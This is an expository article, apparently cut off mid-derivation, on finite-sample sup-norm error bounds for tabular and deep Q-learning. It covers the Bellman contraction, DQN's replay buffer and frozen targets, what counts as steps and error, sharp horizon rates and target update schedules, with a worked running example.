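# How many steps Q-learning with a neural network needs: finite-sample bounds on the largest error

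## Q-learning with a neural network, and what a bound on its steps says

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is an algorithm from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. The program estimates the long-run reward of each available action in each situation, and it corrects the estimate after each new observation. In small problems, the estimates fit in a table with one entry per situation and action. A neural network replaces the table in larger problems, and the method is then called deep Q-learning, which *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced for agents that learn video games from screen images.

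A finite-sample bound for Q-learning is a theorem that limits how far the estimates can be from the true values after a given number of steps. Few such bounds existed until fairly recently. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes how early analyses let the number of samples go to infinity while everything else stayed fixed. Such results show that the estimates converge, but not how many steps they need.

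In deep Q-learning, "steps" has at least three meanings and "far from the truth" has more, so two theorems whose rates look the same can be about quite different things.

### The function to learn

In a Markov decision process, an agent takes an action a in a state s of its environment and receives a reward r, and the environment moves at random to a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. Each observed quadruple (s, a, r, s′) is called a transition and is the unit of data.

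A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards, so that a reward k steps later counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one. A Q-function assigns a number to each pair of state and action. The optimal Q-function, Q*, gives the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. An agent that knows Q* can act optimally by taking the action with the largest value in each state.

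The horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. At γ = 0.9, the horizon is 10, and a reward loses half its weight after about 6.6 steps.

In the running example, γ is 0.9, every reward lies between −1 and 1, and the agent chooses among four actions. The state is a point in the eight-dimensional unit cube, such as eight sensor readings each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The largest possible discounted sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so Q* lies between −10 and 10. The goal is an estimate within 0.5 of Q* at every state and action. An estimate that equals zero everywhere can be wrong by as much as 10, so in the worst case learning has to cut the largest error by a factor of twenty.

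"At every state and every action" is a demand on the sup-norm error, the largest gap between an estimate Q and Q* over all pairs:

‖Q − Q*‖∞ = the largest value of |Q(s, a) − Q*(s, a)|.

### The Bellman operator and why it shrinks the largest error

The Bellman operator T takes one Q-function and returns another:

(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the expected value, over next states s′, of max Q(s′, a′),

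where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available at s′, and r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. In words, T looks one step ahead and trusts Q for everything after that. Q* is the fixed point: TQ* = Q*, since looking one step ahead and then acting optimally is the same as acting optimally.

The operator brings any two Q-functions closer together by a factor of γ in sup norm. The proof takes a few lines. Let D be the largest gap between Q₁ and Q₂. At a next state s′, let a₁ be the best action according to Q₁. Then

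max Q₁(s′, ·) = Q₁(s′, a₁) ≤ Q₂(s′, a₁) + D ≤ max Q₂(s′, ·) + D,

and the same argument works with Q₁ and Q₂ exchanged, so the two maxima differ by at most D. Averaging over next states cannot make the difference larger than D. The immediate reward appears in both TQ₁ and TQ₂ and cancels, and the factor γ multiplies what remains. So TQ₁ and TQ₂ differ by at most γD everywhere.

When Q₂ = Q*, each application of T multiplies the bound on the sup-norm error by γ, so after k applications the error is at most γᵏ times the initial error. Chen and colleagues use this to show that the horizon times the logarithm of (initial error / target error) applications are enough. For the running example that is 10 × ln 20, or about 30, and solving 10 × 0.9ᵏ ≤ 0.5 directly gives 29. The dimension of the state does not affect this number. If T could be applied exactly, 29 updates would reach the target error,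 but T contains an expectation over unknown probabilities at every point of an eight-dimensional cube.

The choice of norm matters because T shrinks the largest gap between two Q-functions but can increase the Euclidean distance between them (the root of the summed squared differences). Suppose two states each have a single action that leads to the first state, and two Q-functions differ by 1 at the first state and agree at the second. After one application of T, they differ by 0.9 at both states. The largest gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.9, but the Euclidean distance has grown from 1 to 0.9 × √2, about 1.27. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the contraction property in the Euclidean norm, which this example shows to be a slip, though their later error bound correctly uses the sup norm, which measures the largest gap. A proof that carries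 squared errors from one update to the next therefore needs more than the contraction property.

### From the table to the network

Q-learning replaces the expectation inside T by a single observation. After a transition (s, a, r, s′), the tabular version changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ),

where α is a step size. Suppose the entry is 2, the reward is 1, the best entry at the next state is 3 and α is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, the gap is 1.7, and the entry moves to 2.17. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the rule as a Monte Carlo approximation of the Bellman contraction. On average the update pulls toward TQ; any single update is noisy because it rests on one random next state.

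The step sizes must shrink for the noise to average out, but they must shrink slowly. Rawat and Rust give the standard conditions: the step sizes sum to infinity, their squares have a finite sum, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Step sizes of α = 1/t meet the first two conditions. An agent that always takes the action with the highest current estimate will generally violate the third. The usual remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest current estimate.

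In the running example, a table would be far too large. Ten cells along each of eight coordinates make 100 million cells, so with four actions the table has 400 million entries, each of which needs many visits. A network with weights W computes Q(W; s, a) for any state, and one transition helps estimate the values at nearby states too. The drawback is that a change of weights that helps at one state also changes the estimates elsewhere, including at states the agent has never seen.

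The standard algorithm is the deep Q-network, or DQN. It runs as follows.

1. The agent acts ε-greedily and stores each transition in a replay buffer, a memory of recent transitions.
2. Every few actions, it draws a minibatch of stored transitions at random.
3. For each one it computes a target y = r + γ max Q(W⁻; s′, a′), where W⁻ is a frozen copy of the weights.
4. It takes one gradient step on W to reduce the average squared gap between Q(W; s, a) and y.
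5. At longer intervals it copies W into W⁻. This is a target update.

Replay lets the algorithm use one transition in many weight updates, as *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, and drawing transitions at random weakens the dependence between consecutive observations. A later version of the algorithm added the frozen copy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports that both devices dramatically improved performance.

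The frozen copy makes the problem tractable to analyze. Between two target updates, the targets depend on a fixed function Q, and for a given state and action the average of y is exactly (TQ)(s, a). *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats each round between target updates as an ordinary regression problem, in which the target equals TQ plus noise with mean zero. In the running example, if the frozen network's values stay between −10 and 10, so do the targets, and the noise never exceeds 20 in size. Each round is thus an attempt to apply the Bellman operator once from noisy data, using a function class that may not contain the result. *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) writes the algorithm as two nested loops, with T target updates in the outer loop and M gradient steps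 for each update in the inner loop. Their T is a number, unrelated to the operator.

### Three things called steps

One training run has a number of transitions, a number of gradient steps and a number of target updates, and people call all of them steps or iterations. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for deep reinforcement learning, lists settings for a DQN agent on Atari games that make the difference easy to compute. The run consists of 200 blocks of 250,000 actions. The agent takes a gradient step every 4 actions and refreshes the frozen copy every 10,000 actions. Leaving aside a brief warm-up before learning starts, the counts are these:

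| Unit | One unit is | Count in the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transition | one observed state, action, reward and next state | 50,000,000 |
| Gradient step | one change of the network's weights | about 12,500,000 |
| Target update | one refresh of the frozen copy | about 5,000 |

A theorem that requires 5,000 steps and one that requires 50 million could both describe this run. Steps can also be counted as draws from the buffer. Each gradient step uses a minibatch of 32 transitions, so the run makes about 400 million draws and uses each transition eight times on average. A proof that treats every draw as new data therefore counts eight times as much information as the algorithm collected.

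Published settings often count steps in different units. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018) reports that its runs of 50 million simulator frames amount to 10 million actions, at five frames per action, and 2.5 million gradient updates. The table of settings in *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* (2017) lists the same interval between target updates as Dopamine, 10,000, but counts it in parameter updates. With four actions between parameter updates, that is one target update every 40,000 actions, which would reduce the 5,000 target updates above to 1,250.

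A bound on gradient steps is no substitute for a bound on transitions, because the ratio between the two varies from agent to agent and changing it can affect performance. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) defines the replay ratio as the number of gradient updates per environment step, and reports that ratios of 4 or more are now common among top-performing agents. The Dopamine settings give 1/4, as does *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) for Rainbow, a descendant of DQN. At a ratio of 4, the same 50 million transitions would go with 200 million gradient steps. More gradient steps on the same data do not always help. In *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), doubling the replay ratio from 1/8 to 1/4 worsened the performance of a variant that trains two Q-functions. The paper's explanation is that each change of weights can alter the agent's behaviour,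 so frequent changes leave the buffer with fewer transitions from any one policy.

Theorems usually specify one or two of these counts, and the reader has to work out the rest. Halgryn and colleagues use n for the number of transitions in one regression and K for the number of target updates. If each round needs fresh data, the total is n × K. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) lists fresh data at each iteration among the assumptions of a well-known 2020 analysis by Fan and colleagues. In the running example, K would be at least about thirty, so a reader who quotes n as the sample size understates the data by a factor of thirty.

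### What "error" can mean

Suppose an environment has two states and one action, and each state leads back to itself. The reward is always 0 in state A and 1 in state B, so Q* is 0 in A and 10 in B. Of every 10,000 transitions in the training data, 9,999 come from A and one comes from B. A network that outputs 0 everywhere has a mean-square error of 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01. Its root-mean-square error is therefore 0.1, well below a target of 0.5. But its sup-norm error is 10, because it outputs 0 in state B, the only state with a reward.

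With finitely many states, if every state-action pair makes up at least a fraction p of the data, the sup-norm error is at most the root-mean-square error divided by √p. In the example, this bound is 0.1/0.01 = 10, which is exactly the sup-norm error. The bound is useless in an eight-dimensional cube, where a single point typically has probability zero. A sup-norm theorem for networks therefore needs another way to rule out tall, narrow spikes in the error, which is why such theorems are rare.

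Some theorems bound a different quantity altogether. Halgryn and colleagues bound the average reward lost by an agent that follows the trained network's preferences, and *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* restates the result of Fan and colleagues in similar terms; both need the training data to cover the states that the relevant policies visit, a condition with the name concentrability. Other analyses measure the Bellman residual, the gap between Q and TQ, which has the attraction that it does not mention the unknown Q*. Since

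‖Q − Q*‖∞ ≤ ‖Q − TQ‖∞ + ‖TQ − TQ*‖∞ ≤ ‖Q − TQ‖∞ + γ‖Q − Q*‖∞,

the sup-norm error is at most the largest residual divided by 1 − γ. Rawat and Rust give this bound for values of states, along with an example that shows it is tight. Add a constant to the true solution everywhere. With γ = 0.9 and a constant of 5, the residual is only 0.5 while the error is 5. To certify an error of 0.5 one needs a residual of 0.05.

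The shifted function also ranks the actions in the right order, so an agent that follows it loses no reward. Zhang and colleagues prove a sup-norm bound and then test it on the Atari game Pong, where they measure the error as 21, the full score, minus the agent's score. This measures lost reward, so a network whose every output was too high by exactly 5 would show zero error.

Theorems differ in which network's error they bound. A user has the last network at the end of training, but *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) bounds the error of a network whose weights are the average over the run. An average can be accurate even when no single estimate is. An estimate that alternates forever between 4 and 6 around a true value of 5 averages to 5 but is always wrong by 1. Averaging the weights of networks also differs from averaging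 their outputs. Suppose a one-neuron network outputs max(0, wx), and w alternates between 1 and −1. The average weight is 0, so the network with that weight outputs 0 everywhere, while the average of the two networks' outputs is |x|/2. Other theorems bound the average of the errors over the run, which guarantees that at least one network from the run has an error within the bound but doesn't identify which one.

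Chen and colleagues define sample complexity as the smallest number of samples that brings the error below a threshold with high probability. A bound on the expected sup-norm error is weaker, but it can be converted into a bound that holds with high probability. If the expected error is 0.05, for example, the chance of an error above 0.5 is at most one in ten. The bound must be on the expectation of the largest error across states, because bounding the expected error at each state separately doesn't allow this conversion. Suppose there are 100 states, and each training run ends up wrong by 10 at one random state and right at the other 99. The expected error at every state is 0.1, but the largest error is 10 in every run.

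Finally, the error may go to zero or only to a floor. *Learning to Hand Off* (2026), an analysis of neural Q-learning for workflows, gives a bound with three terms. The first comes from restricting what the learner can observe, the second is the network's approximation error, and the third falls as Õ(1/T), meaning like 1/T, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Only the third shrinks with more steps. If the first two added up to 0.7 and the third were 100/T, the bound would be 0.8 after a thousand steps and 0.7001 after a million, and it would never reach a target of 0.5 despite the 1/T rate.

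The amount of data can also limit how small the error bound gets. In the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, the bound shrinks geometrically with each target update until it reaches a level of order 1/√N, where N is the size of the replay buffer. More target updates don't improve the guarantee after that, and halving the level takes a buffer four times as large. As one would want, the theorem bounds the sup-norm error of the last network with high probability, though the permitted chance of failure grows in proportion to the number of target updates. By contrast, *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* uses averaged weights and bounds a mean-square error in expectation. Its bound includes a separate approximation term that training does not remove, and it concerns the value of a fixed policy rather than Q*.

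### Assuming the network can hold the answer

Zhang and colleagues' bound has no error floor from the network itself because they assume realizability, which means that some network in the chosen class equals Q* exactly. In their version, the mean-square Bellman residual is zero at some weights W*, so training only has to reach W* or get close. They also need training to start fairly near W*.

A network built from ReLU units, which output max(0, x), computes a function made of finitely many flat pieces. If Q* curves anywhere, no such network of finite size equals it, so realizability fails, although a large network may come very close. Realizability can also fail for a reason that, unlike curvature, is easy to fix. The network of Zhang and colleagues outputs an average of ReLU units, so it can never be negative, whereas Q* in the running example may go down to −10. Adding 1 to every reward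 fixes this, because it raises Q* by 10 everywhere without changing the optimal actions.

Realizability is a condition on Q* alone. Halgryn and colleagues need a condition on every step toward Q*, called Bellman completeness. It requires that applying the Bellman operator to any network in the class give a function that the class can represent or closely approximate. A class that contains Q* can still fail this condition, because the regression targets in the early rounds are far from Q*.

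### Questions to put to a theorem

Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, suggests reading nearly every bound of this kind as a product of three factors: how well the data cover the problem, how complex the problem or function class is, and what the learner has to deliver. This is a good starting point, but deep Q-learning needs more specific questions.

1. Does the number count transitions, gradient steps or target updates? What is the total in transitions, and does the proof treat reused data as fresh?
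2. Is the error a distance from Q*, a Bellman residual, or the reward a policy loses?
3. Is it the largest error over all states and actions or an average, and if an average, under which distribution?
4. Does the bound hold in expectation or with a stated probability, and is the maximum over states inside the expectation?
5. Does it describe the last network, a network with averaged weights, or an unidentified one along the way?
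6. What remains of the bound as the number of steps goes to infinity, and is the remainder below the target (0.5 in the running example)?
7. Does it assume realizability or Bellman completeness? Does it prove that gradient steps find a good network, or assume that too?
8. Are the transitions independent draws or one continuous trajectory, and do they reach every region where the bound must hold?
9. Which constants does the notation leave out, and how do they grow with the horizon, the number of actions and the dimension of the state?

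## Working out the bound for a table of values

A table can hold any Q-function exactly, so realizability and Bellman completeness hold automatically, and sampling is the only remaining obstacle. This section therefore replaces the eight-dimensional cube of the running example with 1,000 states and keeps the rest unchanged, with a discount of 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, four actions and a target error of 0.5. The table has D = |S||A| = 4,000 entries, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

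Synchronous Q-learning is the simplest version to analyze. In each iteration, a simulator draws one next state for every entry and the algorithm updates all the entries together, so an iteration uses 4,000 transitions. We assume the reward depends only on the state and action, so the next state is the only source of randomness.

### A starting error and a noise term

Write H for the horizon 1/(1 − γ), ε for the target error (not the exploration probability in ε-greedy), V(s) for the largest entry at state s and V* for the same quantity under Q*. Let Δₜ be the error Qₜ − Q* after t iterations with a constant step size α. Subtracting the equation Q* = TQ* from the update rule gives, at each entry with sampled next state s′, a decomposition that Chen and colleagues use:

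Δₜ = (1 − α) Δₜ₋₁ + αγ ( Vₜ₋₁(s′) − V*(s′) ) + αγ ( V*(s′) − the expected value of V* ).

As in the contraction proof, the middle bracket is at most the previous sup-norm error. The last bracket is noise with mean zero. It depends on the fixed function V*, not the current estimates, so the noise in one iteration is independent of the noise in the next.

Without the noise, each iteration would multiply the sup-norm error by at most 1 − α + αγ = 1 − α/H. An initial error of H, the worst case for a table of zeros, would fall to at most H × exp(−αn/H) after n iterations.

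The noise accumulates in each entry as a weighted sum, with weight α on the latest draw, α(1 − α) on the one before, and so on. Let N be the largest such sum over all entries and iterations. An error of N in one entry enters the targets of other entries with a factor γ, then the targets built on those with a factor γ², and the total is at most N + γN + γ²N + … = HN. Chen and colleagues make this precise by induction, and the result is

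‖Δₙ‖∞ ≤ H × exp(−αn/H) + HN.

To bound N, note that V* lies between −H and H and that the squared weights add up to about α/2. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded independent terms can stray from its mean, then keeps the noise in one entry at one iteration below γH√(α ln(2/p)), except with probability p. The proof needs this at all D entries and all n iterations at once. A union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities, achieves it with p = δ/(Dn), where δ is the permitted chance of failure overall. Let L = ln(2Dn/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ,

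‖Δₙ‖∞ ≤ H × exp(−αn/H) + γH²√(αL).

Now give each term half of the target. The noise term needs α = ε²/(4γ²H⁴L), and the starting error then needs

n = (H/α) × ln(2H/ε) = 4γ²H⁵ × L × ln(2H/ε) / ε².

For the running example with δ = 0.01, the step size is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ and n is about 1.55 × 10⁸ iterations, or 6.2 × 10¹¹ transitions. These counts include all constants.

### Where each factor comes from

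The factor 1/ε² comes from averaging. With step size α, each estimate averages roughly the last 1/α draws, so the error from noise scales as √α. Halving that error requires dividing the step size by four, and removing the starting error then takes four times as many iterations.

One power of H comes from the H/α iterations over which the starting error fades. The other four come from the step size α. The value at a random next state can differ from its mean by an amount of order H, and feedback through later targets multiplies this by another factor of H. The noise term therefore contains H², and solving for α squares this factor, so 1/α contains H⁴.

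The logarithm ln(2H/ε) comes from reducing the starting error. Here the error must fall from 10 to 0.25, so the logarithm is ln 40, or 3.7. The union bound contributes L, which is about 32 in the example. L grows only logarithmically with the number of entries, so doubling the number of states adds 0.7 to it. A bigger table needs more steps mainly because every iteration has to sample every entry.

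More logarithms come from the step-size schedule. The constant α above has to be chosen in advance for a particular ε, so people often prefer decreasing step sizes. The usual choice, 1/t, meets the classical conditions for convergence but converges very slowly. The starting error shrinks like n^(−(1 − γ)), which is n^(−0.1) in the example, so reducing it by a factor of twenty takes about 20¹⁰, or ten trillion, iterations. With the rescaled step size 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t), the contraction factors multiply to exactly 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n), and the same reduction takes 190 iterations.

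Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, collect the earlier bounds for each schedule. In transitions, without logarithms, they include these:

| Step size at iteration t | Sufficient number of transitions |
| --- | --- |
| 1/t | 2^H × DH⁴/ε² |
| 1/t^(4/5) | DH⁵/ε^2.5 |
| 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t) | DH⁵/ε² |
| constant, of order ε²/H⁴ | DH⁵/ε² |

The factor 2^H is about a thousand at γ = 0.9 and about 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99.

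### The sharp rate

Li and colleagues remove one power of H. They prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1 and ε up to 1, synchronous Q-learning reaches a sup-norm error of ε with probability at least 1 − δ once

n ≥ c × (log n)⁴ × log(Dn/δ) × H⁴/ε²,

where c is an unspecified constant. In transitions the rate is

Õ( |S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) ).

The running example gives 4,000 × 10,000 / 0.25 = 1.6 × 10⁸ transitions, ignoring constants and logarithms. To fit its rewards to the theorem, we add 1 to each and divide by 2. This also halves every error, so ε falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the count quadruples, a constant factor that Õ omits.

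The improvement comes from a tighter bound on the noise. Hoeffding's inequality treats every transition as if it could change the value by the full range 2H. But an agent can't meet that much uncertainty at every step, because the discounted sum of all its rewards has a range of only 2H. Peng (2026) gives a compact version of the argument in *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning*. Let σ(s, a) be the standard deviation of the one-step target, computed with V*. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected discounted sum of σ along the path of any fixed policy is at most √2 × H^(3/2), whereas the crude bound σ ≤ H would give H². With a concentration inequality that uses variances, the noise term is of order H^(3/2)√(αL). Squaring it gives H³, and the contraction time contributes another factor of H, for a total of H⁴.

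The maximizing actions depend on the noisy estimates, so the proof must control the noise under policies that depend on it. Chen and colleagues do this by comparing the estimates with a fixed function Q⁺, which solves a Bellman equation where each target includes an allowance slightly larger than the noise there. If the estimates lie below Q⁺, the allowance offsets the next round of noise and they stay below it, apart from a starting term that shrinks. A mirror-image function bounds the estimates from below. The proof must then show that Q⁺ is close to Q*, and likewise for the lower function.

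A bound with a sharper rate can still give a larger number. With c = 1, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.5, Li and colleagues' condition requires about 9 × 10¹¹ iterations, or 4 × 10¹⁵ transitions. The short proof, with its extra factor of H, needed 6.2 × 10¹¹. At a horizon of 10, the factor (log n)⁴ increases the bound far more than the saved power of H reduces it. The theorem is valuable for how it scales with the horizon, but anyone who wants a usable number for one problem may do better with the cruder argument.

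### Why the maximum costs a horizon factor

If every state has a single action, Q-learning has nothing to maximize over and becomes temporal-difference (TD) learning, the standard way to estimate the value of a fixed policy. Li and colleagues prove that |S|H³/ε² transitions are then enough, up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

A single state that returns to itself, with a random reward of standard deviation σ, shows where the saving comes from. Each update multiplies the error by 1 − α/H and adds fresh noise with standard deviation ασ. Positive and negative noise partly cancel across iterations, so the error settles at a standard deviation of about σ√(αH/2). The short proof doesn't account for this cancellation and multiplies the accumulated noise in one entry, σ√(α/2), by H. This makes its error bound larger by a factor of √H, and the number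 of samples it requires larger by a factor of H.

If the state has two identical actions, each estimate may be right on average, but the larger of the two is too high on average. This excess is positive in every iteration, so it doesn't cancel, and feedback through the targets multiplies it by the full H.

Li and colleagues build their lower bound on this effect. In their example, two identical actions give a reward of 1 and lead back to the same state with probability (4γ − 1)/(3γ), and otherwise to a state where all later rewards are zero. At γ = 0.9, the probability of returning is 0.963 and the true value is 7.5. With a step size of 0.01, a direct calculation gives a long-run estimate that is about 0.4 too high on average, with a random spread of about 0.2. A smaller step size reduces the overestimate but slows the contraction. The proof uses a separate state with one action to handle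 step sizes that are too small or too large for this effect to dominate.

The resulting theorem uses a decision process with four states and two actions. For γ ≥ 3/4, a table that starts at zero, and n at least of order H², the mean-square error in the value of some state is at least of order H⁴/(n log² n). The H⁴ in the upper bound is therefore correct up to logarithmic factors. The theorem covers only plain Q-learning with constant or rescaled linear step sizes. Algorithms that first estimate the transition probabilities, and a variance-reduced form of Q-learning, need on the order of DH³/ε² transitions, the best possible rate for any method. In the running example that is 1.6 × 10⁷ transitions, a tenth of the count for plain Q-learning.

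The extra factor of √H in the bound comes only from overestimation. Q-learning's estimates are never lower than TD estimates of the optimal policy's values that start from the same table and use the same draws, because the maximum over actions is never below the entry for the optimal action. Chen and colleagues use this comparison to show that underestimation is only of order H^(3/2)/√n, while the bound on overestimation is of order H²/√n.

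The excess can last longer when two actions are nearly tied. Wang (2026), in *Understanding the Asymptotic Transience of Q-Learning via Distributional Expansion*, assumes a unique best action in every state. Under this assumption, the estimates rank the best action first from some random time onward, and after that the maximum creates no new excess. The remaining excess fades as 1/n, faster than the ordinary noise, which fades as 1/√n. But in an example with one state and two actions, Wang shows that the coefficient of 1/n grows at least in proportion to 1/gap, where the gap is the difference in value between the actions. If the excess were 1/(gap × n) and the noise 1/√n, a gap of 0.01 would make the excess 100/n, and the noise would be larger than the excess only after 10,000 iterations. A worst-case theorem has to cover gaps of every size, including zero.

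### Learning from one trajectory

A real agent follows one trajectory and updates one entry per transition, without a simulator to visit every entry in turn. Its progress therefore depends on the entry it visits least. Let μ_min be the long-run fraction of time the trajectory spends at its rarest state-action pair. *V-SHARE* (2026) averages the update over these long-run frequencies and finds that, with a step size of 1, the averaged update contracts the sup-norm error by a factor of 1 − μ_min(1 − γ). With step size α the factor is 1 − αμ_min/H, so shrinking the error by a constant factor takes about H/(αμ_min) transitions.

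This replaces D with 1/μ_min in the rate. The two are equal if the agent visits all pairs equally often, and otherwise 1/μ_min is larger. Suppose the agent is in the rarest state for one step in 10,000 and chooses its rarest action there 2.5% of the time. Then 1/μ_min is 400,000, and the number of transitions rises from 1.6 × 10⁸ to 1.6 × 10¹⁰.

The trajectory also needs time to get around. Li and colleagues measure this with the mixing time, the number of steps after which the distribution of the current pair is close to its long-run distribution from any starting point. Their bound for one trajectory is

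Õ( H⁴/(μ_min ε²) + H × t_mix/μ_min ),

where t_mix is the mixing time. The second term is a waiting cost that barely depends on ε. With even visits and a mixing time of 1,000, it is 4 × 10⁷ transitions in the running example, a quarter of the first term.

Peng reduces the waiting cost with a different measure, the hitting time h: the longest expected time to reach one given pair from another, on the trajectory read backward. The theorem assumes a finite problem with rewards between 0 and 1, a fixed policy for collecting data that eventually reaches every pair from every other, a table that starts at zero, and 0 < ε ≤ 1. The step size is

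α = ε²/(4096 H³L), with L = log( 64DH(n + 1)/(δεμ_min) ),

and the last table has a sup-norm error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

n ≥ C × ( H⁴L/(μ_min ε²) + h ) × L

for some universal constant C. Here n counts transitions. Apart from logarithms, the step size is proportional to ε² and the leading term to 1/ε², while the waiting cost is simply added.

When the mixing time exists, h is at most of order t_mix/μ_min up to a logarithm, so Peng's bound reduces the waiting term by at least a factor of H. The reduction can be much larger, as in Peng's example of two states with two identical actions each and a trajectory that nearly always alternates between the states. As the alternation becomes exact, the mixing time goes to infinity because the agent's current state depends on its starting state for longer and longer. The hitting time stays at 4 because the agent still visits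 every state-action pair promptly.

An entry that the trajectory never visits keeps its initial value, whatever the step sizes, so some waiting is unavoidable. Peng constructs problems in which reaching any target error below H with probability 1 − δ takes at least (h/8) × ln(1/δ) transitions.

The constants are still severe. With even visits, ε rescaled to 0.25 and δ = 0.01, Peng's step size is about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. At that step size, a state that returns to itself with the maximum reward needs about 6 × 10¹⁴ transitions just to lose its starting error. The prescribed step size also depends on μ_min, which an agent rarely knows. To get around this, Peng uses the first half of the data to count visits, sets the step size from the smallest count, and trains a new table on the second half, which preserves the rate. The quartic horizon factor is again due to the maximum in the Q-learning update.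 For a fixed policy, *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) gives a cubic factor, also with an additive hitting time.

All of these one-trajectory theorems fix the data-collecting policy in advance, but a DQN agent changes its policy as it learns. Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, allow the policy to depend on the current estimates. The agent acts uniformly at random with some probability and otherwise uses a softmax rule, which favors actions with high estimates but changes smoothly with them. They assume only that some policy can reach every state from every other. The number of transitions still grows as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, but with a worse dependence on how well the agent explores. Their proof relies on this smoothness, so it excludes exact ε-greedy, where a tiny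 change in the estimates can switch the preferred action. Nanda and Chen know of no finite-time analysis of exact ε-greedy, which DQN uses.

### How often to refresh the targets

So far, every update has used the latest table to compute its target. DQN uses a frozen copy of its network instead, and *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (Weissmann, Aach and colleagues, 2026) studies the same method with a table. In each round, the algorithm makes K updates toward targets computed from a frozen table, with step sizes that decrease like 1/k, and then replaces the frozen table with a copy of the latest one.

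A round with K updates approximates the Bellman operator with an error of order 1/√K. If K is the same in every round, it must be of order 1/ε² to give the accuracy needed at the end. The number of rounds grows as H × log(H/ε), so the total number of updates includes a factor of log(H/ε). Early rounds don't need this precision. When the estimates are off by 10, an error of 1 in applying the operator does little harm, and later rounds shrink it.

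Weissmann and colleagues therefore let the intervals grow geometrically, so that the later rounds account for most of the cost and the logarithm disappears. Let ξ be a lower bound on the probability of sampling each state-action pair at every step. For an expected sup-norm error of ε, their totals are

- with the best constant interval, of order H⁴ × log(H/ε) / ( ξ²ε² log(2/(1 + γ)) ), which behaves like H⁵ × log(H/ε)/(ξ²ε²) when γ is close to 1;
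- with growing intervals, of order H⁵/(ξ²ε²).

In the running example, both schedules use 72 rounds. In the growing schedule, each interval is about 3.5% longer than the one before, so the last is about eleven times as long as the first. According to the schedules' formulas, the growing intervals total 26% less than the constant ones. At a target error of 0.005, they total about 60% less.

The difference was larger in the experiments. On a small grid world with 52 state-action pairs, Weissmann and colleagues ran constant intervals of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 updates with 50 random seeds each. The sup-norm error fell quickly with short intervals but leveled off at a substantial value, while with long intervals it kept falling slowly. With the growing schedule, it fell quickly early on and didn't level off. Growing intervals also made training more stable in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing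 task, where they used a DQN with plain stochastic gradient descent.

On the proven rates, frozen targets look no better than ordinary Q-learning in a table. The horizon factor is H⁵ instead of H⁴, and the exploration factor is 1/ξ², which is at least D². With all constants included and uniform sampling, the bounds for the running example are about 9 × 10¹⁵ transitions for the constant interval and 7 × 10¹⁵ for the growing one. But the first part of the analysis holds for any regression method used within a round, including a neural network. A table for the eight-dimensional cube would have 400 million entries and need 1.6 × 10¹³ transitions even at the H⁴ rate, before constants and logarithms.

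## Following the error from one target update to the next

Frozen targets did not improve the rate for a table, but they matter more for a network because they divide training into separate regression problems. Round k regresses the targets y on (s, a) to estimate TQₖ, where Qₖ is the frozen network. The fitted network becomes Qₖ₊₁, the frozen network for the next round. Repeating this for K rounds is called fitted Q-iteration.

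Fan, Wang and colleagues (2019) study DQN in this form in *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning*. They replace the replay buffer with independent draws from a fixed distribution, take a new batch in every round, and assume that each regression finds the best-fitting network in its class. They argue that the first change is mild because DQN's buffer held a million transitions, so random draws from it are close to independent.

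Their analysis also explains why the copy has to be frozen. The expected squared gap between Q(s, a) and y is the squared gap between Q(s, a) and the mean of y, plus the variance of y. With a frozen copy, the variance doesn't depend on the weights being trained. If the same weights also produced the targets, minimizing the loss could distort the targets to shrink their variance. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to next states worth 4 and 0. At γ = 0.9 the targets have a variance of 3.24, and moving the two values closer together would reduce it even if both values were already correct.

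### Adding up the errors of the rounds

Let eₖ = Qₖ₊₁ − TQₖ be the error of round k, whether it comes from too little data, unfinished training or a class with no good fit. By the contraction property,

‖Qₖ₊₁ − Q*‖∞ ≤ ‖Qₖ₊₁ − TQₖ‖∞ + ‖TQₖ − TQ*‖∞ ≤ ‖eₖ‖∞ + γ‖Qₖ − Q*‖∞.

If no round has an error above η, then K applications of this inequality give

‖Q_K − Q*‖∞ ≤ γᴷ‖Q₀ − Q*‖∞ + η(1 + γ + … + γᴷ⁻¹) ≤ γᴷ‖Q₀ − Q*‖∞ + η/(1 − γ).

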